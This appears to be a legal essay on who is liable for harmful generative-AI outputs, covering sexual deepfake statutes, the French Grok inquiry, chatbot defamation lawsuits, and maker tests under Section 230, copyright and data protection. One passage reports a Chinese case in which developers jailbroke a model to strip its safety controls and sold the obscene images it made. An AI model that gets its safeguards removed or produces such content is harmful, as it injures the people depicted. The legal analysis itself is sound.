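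Since managers seldom admit to a criminal purpose, courts infer it from what the company did. Just Security compares Backpage with FedEx and identifies three signs: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company built its business around those criminals.

Detailed help is a difficult sign of a company's purpose to apply to generative AI. Backpage's staff worked on individual ads, while FedEx carried every parcel in the same way. An image generator gives detailed help, since it makes each picture to order, but no employee sees the order. Employees make their choices in the system prompt, the presets and the filters, so a court should look for purpose there. A system prompt that tells the model to comply with requests to undress real people would resemble Backpage's coaching, but a filter that misses some requests would not.

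The second sign favours a company whose model adds illegal content at random, because lawful customers get something they did not want and people who want that content cannot rely on getting it. The same is not true of a company that offers a feature useful mainly for breaking the law.

Business strategy could be the most damaging evidence, because companies write it down. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, describes civil suits in which Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok's makers deliberately chose weak safeguards to attract users. If prosecutors could prove a similar allegation about illegal images, the case against xAI would resemble the one against Backpage more than the one against FedEx, though a company that merely spent too little on filters would still be closer to FedEx.

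The Justice Department has signalled that it wants proof of intent. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the law is neutral about technology, so Just Security expects prosecutors to treat AI developers the same way.

### Five statutes

These doctrines are older than generative AI. Legislatures have since written rules specifically for it, and those rules differ in how much intent they require of a company.

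| Law | Operative words | What the authorities must show | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | "with the sole intent of producing" | The company had that purpose and no other | Civil penalty of up to $200,000 per violation | January 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 5 | "intended purpose", or "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | The company had that purpose, or offered the system without adequate safeguards | Fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2026 |
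| United Kingdom, Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 66I | "for use as a generator of purported intimate images" | A reasonable person would think the tool was for that use | Up to three years in prison, or a fine | 29 June 2026 |
| United States, Take It Down Act | "knowingly publish" | Someone knowingly published the image | Up to two years in prison for images of adults; platforms must remove images on notice | May 2025; removal duty from May 2026 |
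| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Responsibility as a "producer" of online content (translated) | The service generated the content | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service | August 2023 |

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is the hardest to break by accident. It forbids companies to develop or distribute an AI system with the sole intent of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads "sole intent", in another part of the Act, to mean that the harm must be the company's only reason for creating or adopting the system. If the same reading applies here, a company that also intended its tool for another use, such as drawing landscapes, would not break the ban. That would be true even if it knew that half its customers were making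 sexual deepfakes of their classmates and wanted their business.

A separate section covers systems that a company develops or deploys in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime. The section omits the word "sole", but it still does not cover a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself despite its makers' efforts to prevent this.

Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. A company is not liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, or when the company discovers the violation through its own adversarial testing. The testing defence removes one reason for a company to avoid looking for faults.

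The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Offering such a system is illegal if producing this material is its intended purpose. Even without that purpose, it is illegal if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

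This second test is close to negligence. The explanatory text treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Its examples include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and acting on reports. In April 2026 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be held responsible for misuse by others. The final text largely matches this position, but it also requires the safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them.

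The same article treats users more leniently. It applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for people and organisations that use a system professionally, only if they use it "for the purpose of" generating the prohibited material. The explanatory text expressly excludes accidental generation, even on a system with poor safeguards. Holding the company responsible for carelessness but users only for deliberate generation is sensible when the company controls the filters.

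In Britain, too, liability depends on more than what the company says it intended. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A tool counts if a reasonable person would think, in all the circumstances, that it was for that use. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using it without the depicted person's consent. A company with poor records of its safety work might fail to prove this even if the work was good. Directors and managers are personally guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived at it.

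*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) presented the offence as a ban on nudification tools, and the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) describes its target as software designed to strip clothes from images. The offence's wording may cover more than that. It probably excludes a general image generator, but a generator with a "spicy" button that undressed celebrities is a harder case, because a reasonable person might well conclude that the button was made for that purpose.

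A companion offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools that someone "made or adapted for use for creating" child abuse images, and will carry up to five years in prison once it is in force. A supplier has a defence if they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was. The maker has no such defence and must argue that the tool was not made or adapted "for use" in creating such images. The offence does not specify whether a court should judge this by the maker's intention or, as in section 99, by what a reasonable person would think.

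The American Take It Down Act regulates publication, so a company does not break it merely by generating an image. Publishing a realistic sexual deepfake of an adult is a crime only if the publisher acts knowingly, the person depicted did not consent, and the publication either was intended to cause harm or did cause it. A publisher who knew what they were publishing but meant no harm can therefore still be guilty if harm results. The Act's 48-hour removal duty begins when a victim sends a valid request, regardless of anyone's intent. Britain is introducing a similar duty, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*.

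China comes closest to output-based responsibility. Article 9 of its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services makes providers responsible as producers of the content their services generate. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. These duties apply even if the provider had good intentions.

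Chinese courts still look for intent before imposing a prison sentence. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, to four years and 18 months respectively for producing pornographic material for profit. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that the court based its finding of intent on the system prompts they had written, one of which included the words "explicit sexual content is allowed". The court also criticised them for reviewing only the characters' backgrounds and not what the chatbot wrote.

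The outputs helped prove the scale of the offence. In a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, the court classed 3,618 (about 29 per cent) as obscene. The service had 116,000 registered users, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reported that the appeal judges adjourned the case in January 2026 to obtain expert opinions on the technology, and that it was still pending in April. If the experts conclude that the model would have written much of this material without the prompts, the judges will have to decide how much the prompts prove.

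Intent was much clearer in a second case, described in the OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database. A court in Zhejiang province convicted a former games programmer and his team after they altered a model to remove its safety controls and sold the obscene images it produced.

### One forbidden image in a million

Suppose a company runs a general image tool with ordinary filters. Once in a million lawful requests, the tool produces a realistic nude of a real woman when the user asked for a picture of her giving a speech. If the company generates ten million images a day, about ten will be forbidden, or 3,650 a year. Its engineers know the rate but not which requests will fail.

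The company knows in one sense that it will produce forbidden images, but this is only what Simons calls statistical knowledge. A court would probably ask whether the risk was justified, and a rate of one in a million is probably justified for a useful product.

Texas could not penalise the company, because the company built the tool for other purposes. In Britain, a reasonable person would probably not regard the tool as a nudity generator, so the prosecution would fail before the company had to prove anything about its filters. If the company did have to defend its filters, "ordinary" ones might not amount to all reasonable steps.

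The European ban is a closer case. A company that has measured its failure rate can hardly call the failures unforeseeable. But the ban also requires failures to be reproducible, and a random failure that disappears when the user repeats the prompt does not seem to qualify. Engineers can often recreate an image exactly if they have saved the model's settings and the random starting noise, but if that were enough, the requirement would exclude very little. The company's better argument is that a failure rate of one in a million shows its safeguards work, though this holds only if competitors do not achieve much lower rates.

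Under the Take It Down Act, the company probably does not publish the picture by showing it only to the user. If the user posts it, the user may be guilty, and the platform must remove it on request. In China, the company is responsible for each of the ten daily images from the start, although the likely consequence is an order to fix the model.

Now suppose users send the company a thousand reports about one prompt that produces the nude almost every time, and the company ignores them. The output is reproducible, and the company has failed to correct a known fault, so it would probably violate the European ban. In China, it would breach its duty to correct the model. A British jury would be less likely to believe that the company took all reasonable steps, but prosecutors would still have to show what the tool was for. Texas still could not penalise it, because ignoring a fault does not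 make nudity the tool's sole purpose. The Take It Down Act would still apply only to publication and removal.

A company therefore gains little under the Texas law by responding to reports, whereas in Europe its response may decide the case. The European rule is better suited to unbidden output, because a company can usually keep a failure from recurring many times, even though it cannot prevent every first occurrence.

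### The French investigation of X and Grok

French investigators are examining whether X and its owner, Elon Musk, committed crimes through the outputs of the chatbot Grok. The Paris prosecutor was already investigating X over its algorithms when Grok's outputs became part of the case. In February 2026, police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. By then the inquiry covered Holocaust denial that Grok had posted and sexualised images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

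Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor announced that investigating judges were taking over the case (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). She asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. This step requires serious or consistent evidence but does not yet send the case to trial. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. Musk had called the original inquiry politically motivated.

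The request was still at issue at the end of August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reported that Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes. Article 121-3 of the French Penal Code requires intent for serious offences unless a statute allows conviction for carelessness. Under Article 121-7, someone who helps commit an offence is an accomplice only if they do so "knowingly". A company is criminally liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, so the judges will need evidence about particular people at X and xAI.

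It is easier to prove knowing assistance in France than criminal purpose in the United States. In 2021 France's highest criminal court considered whether the cement company Lafarge had been complicit in crimes against humanity by paying armed groups in Syria. It held that an accomplice need not share the main offender's aim, as long as they know of the crime and help bring it about. A company that, like FedEx, had been warned repeatedly but did not want the crime to succeed would therefore be at greater risk in France.

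Even this will be harder to prove for the Holocaust denial than for the deepfakes. Many users openly asked Grok to undress people, so there were offenders whom the companies might have knowingly helped. If no user asked for a false statement about the Holocaust, there is no such offender, and prosecutors would need to show that someone at the company intended the statement or was responsible for it under a special rule.

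*La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that French magistrates might treat X as a co-author of its users' offences. X would then lose the protection that European law gives to hosts, which are generally not liable for user content they don't know about. Losing that protection would not prove intent, which the judges are likely to assess by looking at what managers knew and when. Executives may plausibly say that Grok's first illegal images surprised them, but it would be harder to say this about images it produced after police had searched their office.

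## Who pays when a chatbot invents a damaging statement about someone?

A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. The usual claim is defamation, the civil wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Invented accusations are the clearest kind of unbidden output, because both the user and the company wanted the answer to be true.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that when a model's training data contains little about a person, the most likely next words may be false. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 wrongly reported that Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, when he had only written articles on the subject. People tend to believe such answers because they often include made-up quotations attributed to reputable newspapers.

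### What the victim has to prove

The elements of defamation vary slightly between American states. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams listed five for Delaware. The statement must be defamatory and refer to the plaintiff. The defendant must have published it to a third party, and one reader is enough. The third party must be able to understand that the statement is defamatory, and the plaintiff must suffer injury.

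The First Amendment also requires proof of fault, and the degree depends on who the victim is. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant bore ill will. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), private individuals can recover for harm they prove if the defendant was merely negligent. Where the statement concerns a purely private matter, the Constitution might allow strict liability, but almost every state requires negligence, as the law professor Eugene Volokh notes in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy.

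The actual malice standard suits newspapers better than chatbots. A reporter who writes a false accusation either believes it or has doubts, and an editor usually reads it before publication. When a chatbot generates the same sentence, nobody at the company has seen it, so nobody there has believed or doubted it. Yet a public figure must prove actual malice by the individuals responsible for the publication, not just by the organisation as a whole. Employees know that their model will defame some people, but this is only what Simons calls statistical knowledge.

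Some of the usual evidence of malice is also weaker when a machine wrote the statement. Courts treat a made-up story as a sign of malice because the person who invented it knows it is false. Adams therefore treated an allegation that Google's AI fabricated its sources as favouring the plaintiff. But language models often invent sources by mistake, so an invented source is no evidence of what any employee believed.

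### What courts have decided

By June 2026, Volokh had counted nine American lawsuits over AI defamation (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, 2026). The three American cases below differ mainly in who read the false statement and what the company knew. Two German courts focused mostly on the output.

| Case | Stage | What the decision turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | The reader's belief, the company's conduct and the absence of harm |
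| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | Preliminary injunction against xAI, September 2025 | The output |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Returned to state court, January 2026 | Only which court should hear the case |
| Two companies v. Google, Munich | Preliminary injunction against Google, May 2026; Google said it would appeal | The output and how readers would understand it |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | Whether the alleged publication, conduct and harm could support a claim |

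The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat. After several failed attempts, he got a summary that falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious and confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

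The Georgia court rejected the claim for three reasons (Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, 2025). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, OpenAI had warned him repeatedly, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the model's training data. Second, Walters could not prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes, but the court replied that this would be strict liability, since no amount of care would protect the company. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. He also had not asked OpenAI for a correction,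 which Georgia requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

Goldman thought the case so weak that it offers little guidance. He also observed that OpenAI, because of its dominance, largely sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. The reasoning about disclaimers depends heavily on Riehl having been an unusually wary reader. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects this reasoning to become harder to defend as people trust AI more and check it less.

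Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much stronger claim. In late 2024, it noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had found claims in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. It blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, and alleges that none of the many sources they cited supported the accusation.

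The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive told them the claims were false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It appears to be a private figure, so it would need to prove only negligence. Unlike Walters, it can point to readers who believed the output and acted on it. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, so a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 without considering whether Google was liable.

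Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had complained to Google long before its AI produced the outputs he is suing over. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. On 14 August, according to his complaint, Google's AI falsely stated that people had accused him of raping a minor. The complaint lists 22 such outputs from the following two months, including a statement that he had shot a man in the leg.

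In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She found *Walters* different because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. Delaware law also does not require the reader to have believed the statement. She would not consider Google's disclaimers yet, because she could not tell from the record which warnings the readers had seen.

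The ruling is weak evidence that Starbuck will win, since he only had to show that success was possible. Adams even let him rely on the AI's statements that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Those statements may be worthless, because a chatbot can generate false claims about itself as easily as about anyone else. His letters are better evidence. If they identified the false claims and reached the people responsible, he could show that somebody at Google knew. The court did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed, for this motion only, that it can.

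German courts can order a defendant to stop spreading a falsehood without finding fault, though damages generally require it. In the Hamburg case, Grok's public account on X falsely stated in a post that Campact, a campaigning association, received government money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must now ensure that Grok does not repeat the claim. Campact learned of the statement because the conversation was public, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. A victim might never learn of the same falsehood if it appeared in a private chat.

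In the Munich case, an AI Overview falsely accused a company of, among other things, luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and failing to unlock content they had paid for (Gesetze Bayern, 2026). Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument because the overview was "a self-contained statement" that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable, Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. A Georgia court had accepted a similar argument from OpenAI a year earlier, but in that case the reader had received repeated warnings and did not believe the output.

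English law, unlike American law, does not generally require a claimant to prove that the publisher was at fault. But the Defamation Act 2013 does require serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Tedone doubts that Walters could have met this test, since only one person read the accusation and he recognised it as false. Wolf River's cancelled contracts would be much better evidence of serious harm.

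### Does a complaint make the company responsible?

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, proposes a way to apply actual malice to AI companies. The victim first tells the company about a specific falsehood, ideally one that is easy to check, such as a quotation from an article that does not exist. Somebody at the company then knows that the program is producing it. The company adds the claim to a list, and a filter checks the model's answers against the list before users see them. If the company does not act fairly promptly and the program keeps repeating the falsehood, the company is knowingly or recklessly publishing a false statement.

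A complaint usually comes too late to show that a newspaper knew a statement was false when it published it, because the story is already in print. A chatbot produces a new statement each time someone asks, so a complaint about one answer can alert the company before the chatbot gives the next. Volokh compares the company to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book once someone has told it what the book contains. The analogy fits *Smith v. California*, which protected a bookseller who did not know what he was selling.

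However, a model can produce the same accusation again in different words, whereas a bookshop can remove the book. In the Munich case, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a search on 10 February 2026 returned much the same accusations as earlier searches, even though the companies had already sent Google a formal warning. Volokh accepts that any filter would miss some repetitions and block some harmless answers, and he would require only reasonable steps. A filter that looks only for exact phrases would probably not be reasonable, because AI companies can use a language model to compare meanings. A company should be able to catch an answer that changes "convicted of embezzlement" to "found guilty of stealing from his employer".

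A company's knowledge is harder to establish when the model produces a different accusation from the one reported. Suppose that Starbuck's letters complained only about false claims of sexual assault. Google would then know that those claims were false, but not that its AI would generate a story about a shooting. Treating it as knowing about every future falsehood would come close to the strict liability that the court rejected in *Walters*. But after several invented crimes, Google would know that answers about Starbuck were likely to contain false accusations, and continuing to provide such answers without further checks looks reckless.

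After a person complains about a false accusation, the system could reasonably mention crimes by that person only if it finds a reliable source that reports them. Blocking every accusation against that person would be simpler, but it would let a politician who had taken bribes use one false answer to suppress the true ones.

Some complaints also take more work to assess. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X over AI outputs saying that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, but the court found only that he had failed to register a securities offering. He later settled without admitting the allegations. Grybniak says the outputs continued after he complained. A filter that blocked any mention of fraud would also suppress the true statement that the commission accused him of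 it. The company would instead have to read the court's decision and remove only the false part. Volokh would not make companies investigate disputes over what a credible source reports, but here the source is clear and the AI misstated it.

The complaint also has to reach the right people. Google argued that letters to its lawyers did not show what the people responsible for its AI knew. Adams would not assume that the legal department was not responsible for policing outputs. If complaints to lawyers never counted, a company could avoid liability by keeping them from its engineers. Volokh cites *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that might have disproved its story.

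Even a perfect filter would not compensate anyone for losses suffered before the complaint. Wolf River discovered the false claims only because customers had already left. A private victim can try to recover these earlier losses by proving negligence, but a public figure usually cannot recover them, because nobody at the AI company knew about the falsehood yet.

### What a careful company would have done

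To prove negligence, a plaintiff needs evidence about the precautions a careful company would have taken, which Walters lacked. Volokh borrows from product liability, where a plaintiff can argue that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he suggests checking that quotations exist, or leaving out quotation marks if that isn't feasible. A system could also recheck any answer that appears to accuse someone of misconduct. When he asked GPT-4 for more about a plagiarism allegation it had reported against a law professor, it withdrew the allegation in its next answer. An automatic second check might have caught the error before he saw it.

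Volokh also notes that OpenAI's roughly 100-page report on GPT-4 discusses many kinds of harmful content but never mentions libel or reputation. A company that never considered a risk will struggle to show that it took reasonable care to avoid that risk. But he acknowledges that judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which designs were feasible, and that this could be costly.

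The argument seems strongest against systems that cite their sources. If Wolf River's account is right, Google could have checked whether the pages it cited mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general, without knowing anything about Wolf River.

Henderson and colleagues argue that courts should consider how a system is designed. A system that only quotes existing text does not invent accusations, though it may repeat someone else's. A system that retrieves documents before it writes can use them to check its answer, but it can also misread them. Developers can train a model to decline questions it cannot answer reliably. These choices can affect whether a company can claim immunity under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, and whether it is liable if it has no immunity. The researchers oppose both broad immunity and broad liability,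 and want the law to encourage investment in safer designs.

If a disclaimer is enough to defeat a defamation claim, a company can protect itself without making its answers more accurate. The person it defames has not agreed to the terms of service and may never have seen the warning. A warning is more relevant to what readers believed. It may show that Riehl was not misled, but it does not undo the harm if Wolf River's customers read an answer and went elsewhere.

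### When a user repeats the falsehood

In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers the argument that AI answers are a useful first attempt at research, which the user should then check. He calls this perhaps the strongest argument for protecting AI companies. This argument also shifts much of the responsibility to users who publish an answer without checking it.

Under ordinary defamation law, repeating someone else's libel is a new publication, and copying it accurately is no defence. Fuller (2026), in *Defamation by AI*, warns that claims against people who republish invented accusations could multiply even if AI companies keep winning their cases. Republication may do far more harm than a private chat, because a newspaper or a popular post can spread the falsehood to thousands of readers.

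In *Whodunit?*, Stephen Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who uses AI, perhaps unknowingly, to gather news on a niche subject. The AI invents a scandal, the blogger posts it in good faith, and the post goes viral. Pearson proposes a "negligence shield" that would make users liable only if they acted intentionally or recklessly. He argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to understand complex and unpredictable systems, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage them from using AI. The shield would also give companies a reason to catch careless uses themselves.

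American law already protects a blogger who took reasonable care, because even a private victim must normally prove negligence. The shield would therefore help only careless users. Pearson's point about complexity is also less persuasive here than for an image generator. The blogger can read the accusation before posting it, and doesn't need to understand neural networks to know that a scandalous claim about a named person needs checking. If the chatbot's answer cites a source, reasonable care may require only opening the link.

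Reasonable care should still depend on the user and the tool. A professional journalist should do more than a hobbyist, and a user who did not know that a news service relied on AI should not be blamed for ignoring the risks of AI. A user who had seen repeated warnings has less excuse. The disclaimers that helped OpenAI against Walters would therefore have counted against Riehl if he had published the accusation.

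Public figures could be left without a remedy even if a false accusation is widely published. Suppose a less experienced reporter had believed the accusation against Walters and published it. Even if the reporter had been careless, Walters would have had to prove that the reporter knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI could have argued that none of its employees knew about the accusation. Neither would have had to pay, even if Walters had lost his radio show.

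If the victim is a private person, the careless reporter would be liable. The company might be too, if its own negligence contributed and it could have foreseen that someone would repeat the claim. Pearson's shield would remove the reporter from the case, so the victim would have to prove that the company was negligent. This would be reasonable if companies had to pay for their systems' falsehoods regardless of fault, but under the reasoning in *Walters* the victim could end up with nothing.

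In England, a blogger who causes serious harm may be liable without having been careless, but has a defence if they reasonably believed publishing the statement was in the public interest. In either country, a blogger who learns the accusation is false should correct it quickly. American courts can treat a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice. A blogger can also delete a false post much more easily than a company can stop a model from generating the claim again.

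## Who counts as the maker of an output, the user or the company?

When someone sues an AI company over a false accusation or a sexual image, the company can reply that it did not make the output, because the user typed the prompt and the company only supplied the tool, as a manufacturer supplies photocopiers. If a court agrees, the company is an intermediary, and the law usually treats intermediaries leniently. Otherwise, the company is responsible for the output as its own.

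Three areas of law have separate tests for this, all of them older than generative AI.

| Area of law | Who counts as the maker | If only the user does | If the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (United States) | Anyone who created or developed the content, even in part | The company is immune from most civil claims | A victim can sue the company |
| Copyright (United States) | Whoever caused the copy | The company is generally liable only if it intended the infringement or profited from infringement it could control | The company is liable whatever it intended |
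| Data protection (UK and EU) | Whoever decides why and how to use the personal data | The company has few duties of its own | The company needs a lawful basis and may owe compensation |

A user is plausibly the maker of a forbidden picture if they asked for it, but not if they asked for a beach scene and the system produced the forbidden picture anyway. In the second case, if the company is not the maker either, the victim may have nobody to sue.

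### Section 230: who created or developed the content

Under Section 230, an online service is immune only for information that someone else provided. A provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. One item can therefore have several providers, and a service that helped develop it is not immune for it.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a service develops content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The case concerned a flat-sharing website that required users to state their sex and whether they had children, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court gave the example of an editor who receives a message saying that a named person did not steal a work of art. The editor remains immune after correcting the spelling,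 but can be sued after deleting the word "not", because that change makes an innocent message libelous.

A chatbot that adds an accusation to an innocent request does much the same as that editor. Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the model added the claim that Walters had embezzled money. Immunity is more plausible when a user pastes in a libellous letter and asks the chatbot to fix the grammar, because the user supplied the unlawful part.

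The most useful precedent for AI companies is probably *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A Google search result had shown Colin O'Kroley's name just after the words "indecency with a child", because Google's software had joined fragments of two unrelated entries in a list of court cases. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune, although no person had written the misleading combination. An AI company could argue that a language model also rearranges other people's text, though more thoroughly. But the words in Google's search result all came from the page it linked to. If Wolf River's account is right, its customers read an accusation that none of the cited pages contained.

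Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that Section 230 does not protect a system that writes poetry or polemics, because it goes beyond selecting other people's content. The Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote the section, have said that it does not cover generative AI, though their opinion does not bind judges. No court appears to have settled the matter by early December 2026. A suit by three Tennessee teenagers against xAI might do so, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

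### Copyright: who caused the copy

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property, so copyright lawyers argue instead about who caused the copy. Copyright infringement requires no guilty mind, so a person who copies a protected song by accident still infringes. American courts soften this rule by requiring "volitional conduct", which means the defendant must have caused the copy, not merely owned the machine that made it.

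The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Cablevision, a cable company, let customers record programmes on hard drives at its premises, and television companies sued it for copying. The Second Circuit held that the customers made the copies, because volition comes from "the person who actually presses the button". It contrasted a command to a machine, which obeys automatically, with a request to a shop employee, who decides whether to make the copy. The court left open whether a company could contribute so much that it would be liable even though somebody else had pressed the button.

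An AI system responds to prompts automatically, but unlike Cablevision's customers, the user does not choose the work that comes out. The National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) notes that the US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI to commissioning an artist with general instructions. The Office used this comparison to explain why users often cannot claim copyright in the results. If users have too little control over an output to own it, they may also have too little to be liable if it infringes. This argument is much weaker for a user who designs a prompt to extract a particular protected work.

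Justice Antonin Scalia drew a similar line in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). He thought that a photocopier and a video-on-demand service both respond automatically to customers, but that the video service is responsible for its copies because it chooses the content. An AI company chooses its training data, but in such large quantities that it seldom chooses any particular work.

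The distinction became more important in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, which means it either encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. An AI company that counts as the maker of a copy is liable even without fault, while one that helped the maker is usually not liable. If neither the user nor the company caused the copy, there is no infringement to which anyone could have contributed.

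In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for ChatGPT's reproduction of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI, which argued that users produce the outputs by prompting. The court rejected this argument because the prompts were simple, whereas OpenAI had selected the training data and had designed and run the models, which had memorised the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal. Its reasoning applies even more strongly to unbidden output, because the prompts in this case had asked for the lyrics, and a user who never mentioned the song would have contributed less.

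The Munich judges treated the outputs as OpenAI's own. Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, proposes a milder rule for German law, under which a company can be liable for an output without counting as its maker. The company would not itself commit the wrong when its system generates unlawful content, but it would have to take reasonable care to prevent such content and stop it from recurring. This duty would usually begin when a victim or a trusted third party notifies the company, and riskier products would require stricter monitoring. Feng does not think AI companies can use the European Union's protection for hosts, because hosts store what users give them and a model's outputs do not come from users.

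### Data protection: who determined the processing

The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) put most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Two parties can be joint controllers, so a court that applies this test does not have to choose between the user and the company.

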